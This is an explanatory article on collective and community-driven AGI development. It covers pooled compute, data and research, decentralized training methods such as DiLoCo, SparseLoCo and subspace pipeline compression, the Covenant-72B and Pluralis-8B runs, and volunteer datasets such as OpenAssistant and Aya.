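# Collective and community-driven development of artificial general intelligence

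## What collective development means and what contributors can pool

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems, that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can. Collective development is the attempt to build AGI by pooling computers, data, separately built systems or research from many people and organisations. The usual alternative is single-lab development, in which one organisation owns or rents the computers, holds the data, employs the researchers and controls the model. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, credit almost all recent progress in language models to a few large companies with vast computing centres. They object that outsiders cannot examine or repeat work these companies do not disclose, and that smaller institutions with useful private data lack the computers to train models on it.

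The early collective projects all built something much narrower than AGI, but they are relevant here because of how they divided the work. Some parts of making a large model are far easier to divide among contributors than others.

### How a large model is made

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, together with a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

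p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Pretraining is the search for weights that make the model assign high probability to real text. At each step, the computers run a batch of text through the model and measure how badly it predicted that text, which is called the loss. They then compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. They shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat the process with a new batch.

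BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international research collaboration built in 2022, illustrates the scale involved. It has 176 billion weights. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining covered 366 billion tokens at about four million tokens a step, or roughly ninety thousand steps. Training used 384 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) in a single French supercomputer for three and a half months. The engineers ran several copies of the model side by side, fed each a different slice of the batch, and synchronised them at the end of every step. This synchronisation is routine inside one building but is the main obstacle when training over the internet.

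A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For BLOOM, these were tasks phrased as instructions in ordinary language, and fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, under four per cent of the pretraining total. Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person who compares two answers, a second model trained on such comparisons, or a program that checks whether code runs.

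Outsiders could contribute at each of these stages. Before pretraining, people can supply text or choose which text to include. During pretraining, they can lend processors. In the design Luo and colleagues propose, each site downloads a snapshot of the weights from a central server, trains on its own machines for a while, and sends back only the changes. The same method works for fine-tuning, so an institution can train the model on records it will not hand over. Volunteers can also write example instructions for fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning they can rate answers or set problems with checkable solutions. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model again or connect it to other systems.

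### The four things that can be pooled

Compute is the most literal resource that contributors can pool. Pooled training means training one model on computers that belong to many owners and are linked by the internet. Owners can also pool machines to run an existing model, which takes less computation. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* describes a network in which each participant loads part of a large model and serves it to the others. Together, people with ordinary consumer GPUs can use or fine-tune a model that none of them could hold alone. The network produces up to six tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, which is fast enough for a chat.

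Most people already contribute data and feedback, usually without having decided to. In *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005), Lucy Vanderwende of Microsoft Research proposed extracting everyday knowledge from web pages automatically, and treated the people who wrote those pages as volunteers who had contributed "without explicitly intending to do so". Pretraining on web text extends that idea to a far larger scale, and critics object to calling these people volunteers. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) calls the present practice extractive and proposes models built only on material that people give knowingly, following Wikipedia's example. It concedes that such a dataset may never match the commercial ones in size and quality. Federated training is a third arrangement, in which each owner keeps their data, trains locally and shares only weights or updates.

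Component systems are finished systems, built separately, that divide tasks and act together as a composite system. They exchange text or software calls, so contributors don't need to access or change each other's model weights. Feldman and colleagues imagine communities each training a specialised model on a well-curated subset of data, so that the models together cover a wide range of knowledge.

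Research is the easiest contribution to send, because code, negative results and tests of a model's ability can be shared as small files. Other groups can then use them in their own work. When the BLOOM team compared candidate designs, it scored them on 29 tasks from an evaluation toolkit written by a different volunteer group, EleutherAI.

A project can pool some of these and not others. The BLOOM project, for example, pooled data work and research on a large scale but trained its model on a single supercomputer.

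### Open weights are not open development

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run. A company can build a model in private, make every decision about data, size and training itself, and then publish the weights. Meta did this with Llama 3.1, one of the models that participants in the Petals network run. Such a release makes later collective work possible, but a single lab still developed the model.

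Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, distinguish open collaboration from open-access end products, and they place their own group at the most open end of collaboration. Anyone can join EleutherAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, and read or join nearly every research discussion while the work is going on. They contrast this with BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, which held its discussions in an invitation-only workspace that outsiders could not follow. BigScience was still a collective effort, since it published its model and drew in people from dozens of countries. However, it could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in its training corpus because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the data's custodians.

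Conversely, a collectively developed model can be closed. A group of hospitals, for example, could train a model jointly and keep the weights to themselves.

### When volunteer production works

The best-known account of why large volunteer projects succeed is *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002). The economist Ronald Coase had argued in the 1930s that firms exist because using a market has costs. Yochai Benkler, a law professor, wanted to explain how thousands of programmers had written the Linux operating system without a price to attract them or a boss to direct most of them. He described a third way of organising work, beside the firm and the market, which he called "commons-based peer production". Its advantage is that people know their own talents and free hours better than a manager does, and can pick tasks accordingly.

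Benkler argued that the total cost of a project does not limit this kind of production. A job of thousands of hours is feasible if thirty thousand people each do a little. Three other properties decide the matter:

1. The work must be modular, so that people can produce the pieces independently and at different times.
2. Most modules must be small, since the smallest useful contribution sets how much motivation a volunteer needs. A mixture of sizes helps, because keen contributors can then take on more.
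3. Integration must be cheap. This covers both keeping out incompetent or malicious work and combining the rest into a finished product.

One of Benkler's cases easily meets all three. NASA's Clickworkers project asked the public to mark craters on maps of Mars, a few minutes at a time. More than 85,000 people visited in six months, and one-time contributors did 37 per cent of the work. Software averaged repeated markings of the same craters into a consensus that was almost indistinguishable from an experienced geologist's markings.

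Wikipedia, which had about 2,000 volunteers and 30,000 articles in 2002, is nearly as well suited to collective development. Volunteers can write an article on bats without waiting for the one on copyright, and a contribution can be as small as a corrected date. The software keeps every earlier version, and other volunteers can remove a bad edit. Until they do, the damage is limited to one page.

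A pretraining run does poorly on all three counts. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so contributors cannot work on their own schedule and hand in results months later. The pieces are also large. At two bytes per weight, BLOOM's weights alone fill the memory of more than four of the 80-gigabyte processors that trained it. Splitting the model into parts, as Petals does, makes the pieces smaller but adds traffic between them.

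Integration is the most demanding part. In the basic method, each copy of the model produces a gradient that affects every weight, and the copies must combine their gradients before any of them can continue. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would need almost eight hours to send one set of gradients for a model of BLOOM's size, whereas the supercomputer that trained BLOOM finished a step in under two minutes. Quality control is also harder than in an encyclopedia, where an editor can find a false sentence and delete it. A faulty gradient changes billions of weights at once, which makes the error hard to find and remove.

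Benkler also observed that when integration is expensive, whoever pays for it tends to want to own the result, and volunteers become discouraged when someone else owns what they made. This ownership problem may prove as serious for collective AI as the engineering, since a training run needs a well-funded integrator more than an encyclopedia does.

The other parts of the process, such as finding texts, writing instructions and rating answers, can be split into small, independent tasks whose results are fairly easy to combine. Volunteers have worked mostly on these parts.

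### The early projects

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, pooled knowledge. Its founders wanted computers to have the everyday understanding that people take for granted, and they asked the public to type it in. A visitor might read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, and add that people with colds sneeze. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, counted about 400,000 such pieces from about 8,000 users; two years later Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, gave 700,000 sentences from over 14,000 authors. Plain English made contributing easy and moved the difficulty to integration. About a third of the early entries fitted none of the patterns that Singh had devised for sorting them, and when Vanderwende had a judge rate a sample, the judge threw out a fifth as nonstandard or garbage. (Her automatic extractor did slightly worse, at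 26 per cent.)

SETI@home pooled compute from home computers, which from May 1999 searched radio telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. It had about one million active participants at its peak (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, *SETI@home*, 2025), and over five million people joined in its first ten years (*Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts*, 2011). The work was ideally modular because each computer received 107 seconds of data from one narrow band of frequencies and could process it independently of the others. To catch errors and cheats, the project ran each job on two machines and accepted the result only if they agreed. This halved the useful computing power until the organisers began to exempt machines with a good record, which reduced the loss to a few per cent. Folding@home applied the same model to simulations of how proteins fold (*Scientific collaborations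 in astronomy between amateurs and professionals*, 2011).

Feldman and colleagues suggest a modern SETI@home as one way to train a community's model. SETI@home is excellent evidence that huge numbers of people will lend idle machines, but much weaker evidence about training, because its computers never had to exchange data with one another. Over its life, SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, BLOOM's pretraining took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, in three and a half months.

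EleutherAI pooled research and data. It began in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept private, and its first members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and released a series of models that ended with GPT-NeoX-20B, at the time the largest English language model available to the public. The group has no formal membership, so nobody can say how many people took part. The computers came from donors, including cloud companies, rather than from members' homes. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers can lose interest, deliver late or fail to deliver.

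BigScience, which ran for a year and a half from January 2021, was the largest of the language-model efforts. Over 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly to something it released. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) traced contributions to 308 participants in 38 countries, spread over 30 working groups. Participants mainly pooled their judgement about data. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the project's list if they agreed to select the sources and guide the processing, which is almost exactly what Benkler means by self-selection. Participants and partner communities identified 252 sources this way, though a general web crawl supplied 38 per cent of the final corpus. At other events, volunteers wrote more than 2,000 prompts, the instructions that turn existing datasets into training tasks.

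The compute came from a French public grant, and the supercomputer's availability fixed the date by which the corpus had to be ready. Ideally, the groups would have set rules for handling data before choosing sources, and chosen sources before cleaning and analyzing the data. To meet the deadline, they did much of this in parallel, Akiki and colleagues write, "with more or less success depending on the aspects". People who had joined to work at their own pace therefore had to work to a fixed schedule.

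By then volunteers had also shared a training run on a small scale, when forty of them linked their computers in an ad hoc network and trained sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali.

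## The case for training one model on many owners' computers

Volunteers have shown that pooling computers helps with training small models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one community that finished a training run in 22 days on consumer hardware, when a standard server with eight GPUs would have needed over three months. The companies Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI want to do the same with large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the aim as a training run larger than any one participant could manage. All four companies have already trained models with billions of weights over the internet.

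### Why the companies want to pool computers

Pluralis has made the fullest case. Its *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) proposed a publicly owned competitor to the few companies that would otherwise collect most of the money from AI. Long expected critics to object that a scattered network will always cost more than a data centre. He replied that home computers need no cooling plant, which he put at about 40 per cent of a data centre's running costs, and that owners can put machines next to cheap power, such as generators that burn landfill gas. He also argued that little is lost when a GPU idles between training steps if its owner uses it for other things too.

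Long's main argument, however, was that an open network could assemble more compute than any company. He expected models to keep improving with more compute. Customers go to the best model, so a developer can recover a high training cost if its model beats the competition. His example of an open network was Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some seventy times the power needed for the 350,000 processors that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. He conceded that unpaid volunteers had never assembled anything comparable, so his argument depends on paying people. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract hardware on that scale, but it is weaker evidence about training, because mining machines, like SETI@home's, barely communicate with each other.

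*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis's report on its largest run, adds that universities, independent researchers and individuals own a great many GPUs that ordinary training software cannot use, because it assumes identical chips, very fast links and a fixed set of machines. The team also hopes that contributors can earn money by taking part. In its design, each contributor holds only part of the model, so nobody can copy the whole, and the contributors can keep its value among themselves.

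Covenant AI is more concerned with who can take part. Prime Intellect and Nous Research accepted only approved contributors for their pretraining runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) argue that this restriction falls short of democratic participation. They want runs to be permissionless, meaning open to anyone who meets the published technical requirements.

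### The bandwidth problem

Ordinary training over home connections is hopeless for a large model. Epoch AI worked through the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, on a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second:

- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000
- Time per update: 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days
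- Total: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of two accounts for each node (one participant's computer or group of computers) having to both send and receive. On the same assumptions, nodes could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million weights in under ten minutes.

Nodes can reduce the data they exchange by sending updates less often, including fewer values in each update, or using fewer bits for each value. Alternatively, they can split the model between them and exchange something smaller than gradients.

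### DiLoCo: train alone, then merge

Google DeepMind researchers reduced the number of exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, used two nested loops:

1. Every node starts from the same weights θ and trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps. The inner optimizer is AdamW, a standard method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
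2. Node r subtracts its new weights θ_r from the starting ones. The difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r, is its pseudo-gradient, which summarises H steps of learning in one set of numbers.
3. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients into Δ̄ and use the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step.
4. Every node loads the new shared weights and begins the next round.

The outer step uses momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds:

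m ← βm + Δ̄
θ ← θ − α(Δ̄ + βm)

Here α sets the size of the outer step, and β sets how long old directions persist. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) points out that each node keeps its inner optimizer's state between rounds, so it doesn't need to send that state.

In the main experiment, eight nodes each trained a copy of a model with 150 million weights and merged their copies every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same compute and data but synchronised at every step. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. However, the largest model Douillard and colleagues tried had 400 million weights.

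Prime Intellect scaled the method up to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, which it trained on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 nodes took part, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then sent its pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per value. Lidin and colleagues put the average synchronisation time at 8.3 minutes, so the GPUs spent about 82 per cent of their time computing.

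DiLoCo has two weaknesses as a way to train a model on thousands of people's computers. Every node must hold the whole model, and the trained model gets worse as the same work is split among more nodes. Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Douillard and colleagues did find that extra nodes improved their model, but each one added data and compute, and the benefit faded beyond eight.

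### SparseLoCo: send only the largest changes

Covenant AI's method keeps DiLoCo's rounds and shrinks the messages. In the version that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed, each node keeps a store e_r of changes it has not yet sent, and a round ends like this:

Δ_r = θ − θ_r
s_r = Q(Top-k(βe_r + Δ_r))
e_r ← βe_r + Δ_r − s_r
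θ ← θ − α · (s₁ + … + s_R) / R

Node r shrinks its store slightly, multiplying it by β (0.95), and adds its new pseudo-gradient. Top-k then sets all but the k largest values to zero, and Q rounds each remaining value to one of four levels, which takes two bits. The node sends the result, s_r, and keeps everything else in the store. Finally, all R nodes apply the average of the messages to their weights.

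The store keeps small changes from being lost. Suppose training pushes some weight by 1 unit every round, and only values above 3 are large enough to send. The store for that weight grows from 1 to 1.95, 2.85 and 3.71, and the node sends the change in the fourth round.

In the Covenant-72B run, nodes divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. A value needs 2 bits, plus 12 bits to say where in the block it belongs, since 2¹² = 4,096. The saving for each block is therefore:

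- Uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- Compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
- Ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Positions take up most of each message. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that the encoding took too much work to be worthwhile.

Covenant's nodes also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, so each node uploaded about 4,400 times less than if it had sent 32-bit gradients at every step. That would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one year. Downloads shrink by less, because each node has to fetch every other node's messages, so this traffic grows as more nodes join.

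Sending less did not make the small test models worse. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million weights on eight nodes. Ordinary AdamW training reached a loss of 2.69, DiLoCo 2.76, and SparseLoCo 2.70 while sending about 3 per cent of the values. Over the whole run, a SparseLoCo node sent under 3 gigabytes, compared with about 2,500 gigabytes of gradients in ordinary training. They think the store serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, since both accumulate past changes. In support, they report that removing momentum from DiLoCo raised its loss to 2.87, and that giving each node a private momentum store instead of a shared one brought it back to 2.76.

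SparseLoCo's loss still rose with more nodes. With 50 steps between exchanges, its best loss was 2.78 on eight nodes, 2.80 on sixteen and 2.88 on thirty-two, while AdamW's stayed at 2.69. SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo at each node count, but no one has shown that either method works well with hundreds of replicas of one model.

### Splitting the model by layers

Pluralis instead uses pipeline parallelism because it wants people with a single consumer GPU to take part. Such a card can hold only a few layers of a large model. Long says one layer of Llama 3 70B takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Each node runs a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next node, until the last one produces the predictions. During training, gradients pass back through the nodes in reverse order.

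The nodes therefore exchange the signals between layers, which are also large. In Pluralis-8B, the company's 2026 model, the signal for each token is a list of 5,120 numbers. A text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits at every boundary between nodes, which takes over three seconds to send on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Rough compression does not solve the problem, because the errors it introduces pass from each layer to the next. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) reports that models failed to learn when standard methods compressed the signals 100-fold.

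Their solution was to change the model so that its signals are easy to compress. Each layer of a language model adds its contribution to the signal X it receives. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these contributions to lie in one small subspace, which means that a short list of k coordinates describes them exactly. The rest of the signal comes from fixed tables of tokens and positions, and every node has a copy of these. The sender subtracts the fixed part F and transmits only the coordinates, and the receiver restores the signal:

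sent: C = (X − F)U
restored: X = CUᵀ + F

The matrix U defines the subspace and has k columns. In Pluralis-8B, k is about 51, so the computers send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. This transmission loses no information, but the restriction leaves the model with fewer free weights.

Ramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-weight model, with its layers spread over 64 small GPUs in four regions of North America, Europe and Asia. The links between regions carried 60 to 350 megabits a second. The model trained as fast as it did on machines in one region with links of at least 16 gigabits a second. Without compression, training across the four regions was 13 times slower.

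Larger models suit this arrangement better. For a node that runs L layers of width d on texts of n tokens:

compute ∝ nLd²
traffic ∝ nd/c
compute ÷ traffic ∝ Ldc

where c is the compression factor. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the compute, so the node needs half as much bandwidth for each unit of work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* traces the observation to SWARM, a pipeline method from 2023. The gain has limits: a wider layer also takes more memory, so a large model may need more nodes in the chain, and every extra node adds a delay. Newcomers must also download more weights before they can begin.

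### Reinforcement learning is easier to share

During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing attempts at problems, and each node can do this independently. A node needs a copy of the model and some problems, and it sends back text, which is far less data than a set of gradients. A smaller group of machines then scores the attempts and updates the weights. Reinforcement learning is therefore much closer to Benkler's modular tasks than pretraining is.

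The nodes still have to download updated weights, which take up 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits each. According to Epoch AI, training tolerates attempts from a version of the model two to five steps old, so nodes can keep generating attempts while the new weights arrive.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems, and the company used these attempts to train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. The training method relies on differences in score between several attempts at the same problem, so the system discards any group whose attempts all score the same. As a result, even more of the work goes into generating attempts. The nodes that generated them used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

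INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that hundreds of nodes can share this stage, but it started from a model that someone else had pretrained. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster to train its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI published Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. By the same rule of thumb, this took nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than BLOOM. Nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time, then uploaded their compressed messages to cloud storage. A scoring system on the Bittensor blockchain chose up to 20 messages to use each round.

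An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed at some point. For part of the run, fewer nodes took part than planned, so the organisers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target. Progress stalled late in the run, and they reduced the outer step size α from 1 to 0.65.

Lidin and colleagues report that synchronisation took 70 seconds per round, so the processors spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The connection speeds they give, at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, look too low for this. One node's message is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading twenty of them at 500 megabits a second would take over ten minutes. A node would have needed several gigabits a second to finish in 70 seconds, so the stated limits may have applied to each of its GPUs separately.

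The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in the company's tests. MMLU consists of exam questions from many school and professional subjects, and the other tests cover science and everyday reasoning.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over | Internet | Internet | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
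| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
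| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

Covenant-72B scores far higher than the earlier models trained over the internet. Consilience, which Nous Research trained with a different method of sending only the most important changes, did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers. Compared with the two models trained on single clusters, Covenant-72B scores higher than both on MMLU and ARC-Easy, higher than only K2 on ARC-Challenge, and lower than both on the other four tests. Covenant AI then trained the model further on conversations and worked problems, outside the pooled run, and the results were also mixed. The chat version scored 26.3 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, against 19.1 for K2's chat version, but 63.9 on school arithmetic problems, against 79.0 for K2's.

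The comparison models, LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and the LLM360 project's K2 from 2024, were far behind the leading labs' models by the time Covenant-72B appeared. The training data also differed, and Covenant AI finished training on higher-quality text, so the scores cannot be used to measure how much pooling computers reduced quality. That would take an identical run in one cluster, which Sarfi and colleagues say would be too expensive. Covenant-72B does show that about twenty well-equipped nodes can produce a model of roughly LLaMA-2-70B's quality with a little over half the training compute.

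### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis ran its public experiment from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and published the results in July. Over the 40 days, 330 contributor nodes helped train a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. The run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

The engineers divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines. Contributors' machines joined the middle five stages, and Pluralis kept four machines of its own in each of those. Separate programs passed each text through one machine in every stage and back again. These programs sent more work to faster machines and skipped any that had failed.

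Machines in the same stage also have to keep their copies of the weights similar. In an earlier public run with 7.5 billion weights, Pluralis had them exchange compressed gradients at every step, and waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck. This time each machine updated its own weights, and every 20 steps the group averaged 5 per cent of them in the background, so covering all the weights took 400 steps. A new machine's downloaded weights were already out of date, so it spent its first 400 steps only receiving averages. It then trained for another 100 steps before its own weights were included in the averages.

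Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, and processing stayed at about 170,000 tokens a second apart from two short drops. Per unit of rated computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The main causes of lost speed were network delay and the type of GPU. Machines with the longest delays completed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower GPUs. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits a second made no difference.

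To see whether an unreliable network harmed learning, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Over those steps, the pooled run's loss was more jagged and slightly higher. Many contributors left at once around step 40,000, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps and ended at 2.41. The reference model used the same compressed signals and partial averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm they cause by themselves. The best evidence on compression comes from Ramasinghe and colleagues, who trained a much smaller model, with 640 million weights, on 12 billion tokens. Their compressed version reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 for an uncompressed one.

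Avraham and colleagues then used a model of about one billion weights to find out how much disorder the system can take:

- **Unequal machines.** Learning stayed close to normal when the fastest machines handled ten times as much work as the slowest, with about 87 arrivals and as many departures.
- **Failed averaging.** Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered after the faulty ones had gone. Machines in the public run therefore shut themselves down after two failures in three rounds.
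- **Changing route.** If a text's gradients returned through different machines from those that had processed it on the way out, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher. By then the copies of the weights had drifted apart, and the gradients no longer matched.

### Who could take part

Anyone could join Covenant-72B, but each node needed at least eight B200s, among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs. This suits companies and well-funded groups that own or rent a large server. Pluralis required one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit download connection and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Over half the contributor nodes used high-end gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. An enthusiast could meet these requirements, but the memory alone rules out most home computers.

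Pluralis's contributors depended more on the organiser than Covenant-72B's did. The company's machines in the first and last stages supplied 30 per cent of the pooled computing power, and only its machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". In Covenant-72B, each node could train the entire model, and the organiser mainly had to score and select the results.

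Both projects also limited how many contributors could take part at once. Covenant AI used at most 20 contributions per round, and Pluralis admitted 60 contributors at a time. People tried to join Pluralis-8B from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of these never got a place, usually because the run was full. Raising the limit takes more than admitting more people, because more copies of the same weights drift further apart. Pluralis can make the chain longer instead of adding copies, but this adds delay. Long's argument depends on a network larger than any company's, and so far these methods have kept a few dozen contributors working together at once.

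## The case for building on data and feedback from users

Data is easier to pool than computing power because people can contribute it in small, independent pieces. Advocates of building AI on users' data argue that these pieces could add up to a collection no company has. Models learn from what people write, and the public web holds only part of that. People also produce new material every day as they work with AI systems, but developers usually throw it away, according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). In *Towards Community-Driven Generative AI*, Dautov, Husom and colleagues use programming as an example. Models learn from public code and forums but miss the repositories, chats and issue trackers inside companies, which professionals often trust more. They propose federated training as a remedy.

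Anna Kazlauskas co-founded Vana, a network in which people pool their personal data. She described this to Winn in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* as "a collective action problem". One person's data is worth little alone, but the pooled data of millions is worth a great deal.

### How each kind of data becomes a training signal

| Kind of data | What the person does | How developers train on it |
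|---|---|---|
| Text written for other purposes | Posts an article, an answer or some code for other readers | The model learns to predict the text during pretraining |
| Deliberate annotation | Writes a sample request and a good answer, or improves someone else's | The model learns to produce the answer when given the request |
| Donated conversations | Agrees to share chats with an AI system | Requests become new training problems, and complaints show which answers failed |
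| Preference votes | Picks the better of two answers | A second model learns to score answers as voters would |
| Corrections made during use | Edits the system's output to get a job done | The edited version becomes the answer the model should have given |

Preference votes need the most mathematics. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score r and assumes that

P(a voter prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

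Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than its rival wins 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts a scoring program, called a reward model, until its predictions fit the votes. The reward model then scores answers during reinforcement learning. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, is a well-known source of votes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes a set of a million conversations collected there and through a related demonstration, with 25 models and visitors from up to 210,000 internet addresses.

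A correction provides more information than a vote on which answer was better, because it includes the right answer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which can receive either a yes-or-no verdict after a task or the answer they should have reached.

### Volunteers who write and rate examples

OpenAssistant was the largest early attempt to collect annotation from volunteers. Its founders objected that a few labs kept their human feedback private, so they asked the public to make an open substitute. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. (Machines wrote about 8,600 of the messages.)

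The website divided each conversation into small jobs. One volunteer wrote an opening request, others replied in the role of the assistant or the user, and others labelled the messages or ranked competing replies. Volunteers liked writing opening requests so much that the organisers had to hold a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the first message, and only 10,968 were complete.

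Quality control also relied on volunteers. The software removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and gave writers extra points when others ranked their answers highly. A "Trollboard" listed the users who had attracted the most complaints, so that the few moderators knew whom to check. The contributors were still not representative. A small number of enthusiasts wrote much of the material, 89 per cent of annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26.

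Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on the data consistently beat the models they started from, but the scores they report are less consistent. Falcon-40B's average on common language tests rose from 72.29 to 74.04 after training on the best-ranked conversations, while Pythia-12B's fell from 60.33 to 60.28. The volunteers had taught the Falcon model to hold a conversation but not to program. It beat ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 in a rating of chat answers, 1192 to 1110, but scored 9 per cent on a programming test, where ChatGPT scored 72 per cent.

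The Aya project, run by the research arm of the company Cohere, focused on languages that are scarce in most training data. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries produced 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. One contributor wrote a pair, another edited it, and a third judged the edit. Halfway through, the organisers began to publish a quality score for each person, averaged from other people's ratings, and contributions then became longer and more frequent.

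Coverage was still uneven across languages. Malagasy had 14,597 examples, while Kurdish had 79. Twelve languages had five or fewer contributors each, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one each. Contributors were active for an average of five days, and some misunderstood the task, including one who submitted 3,684 entries that were not phrased as requests.

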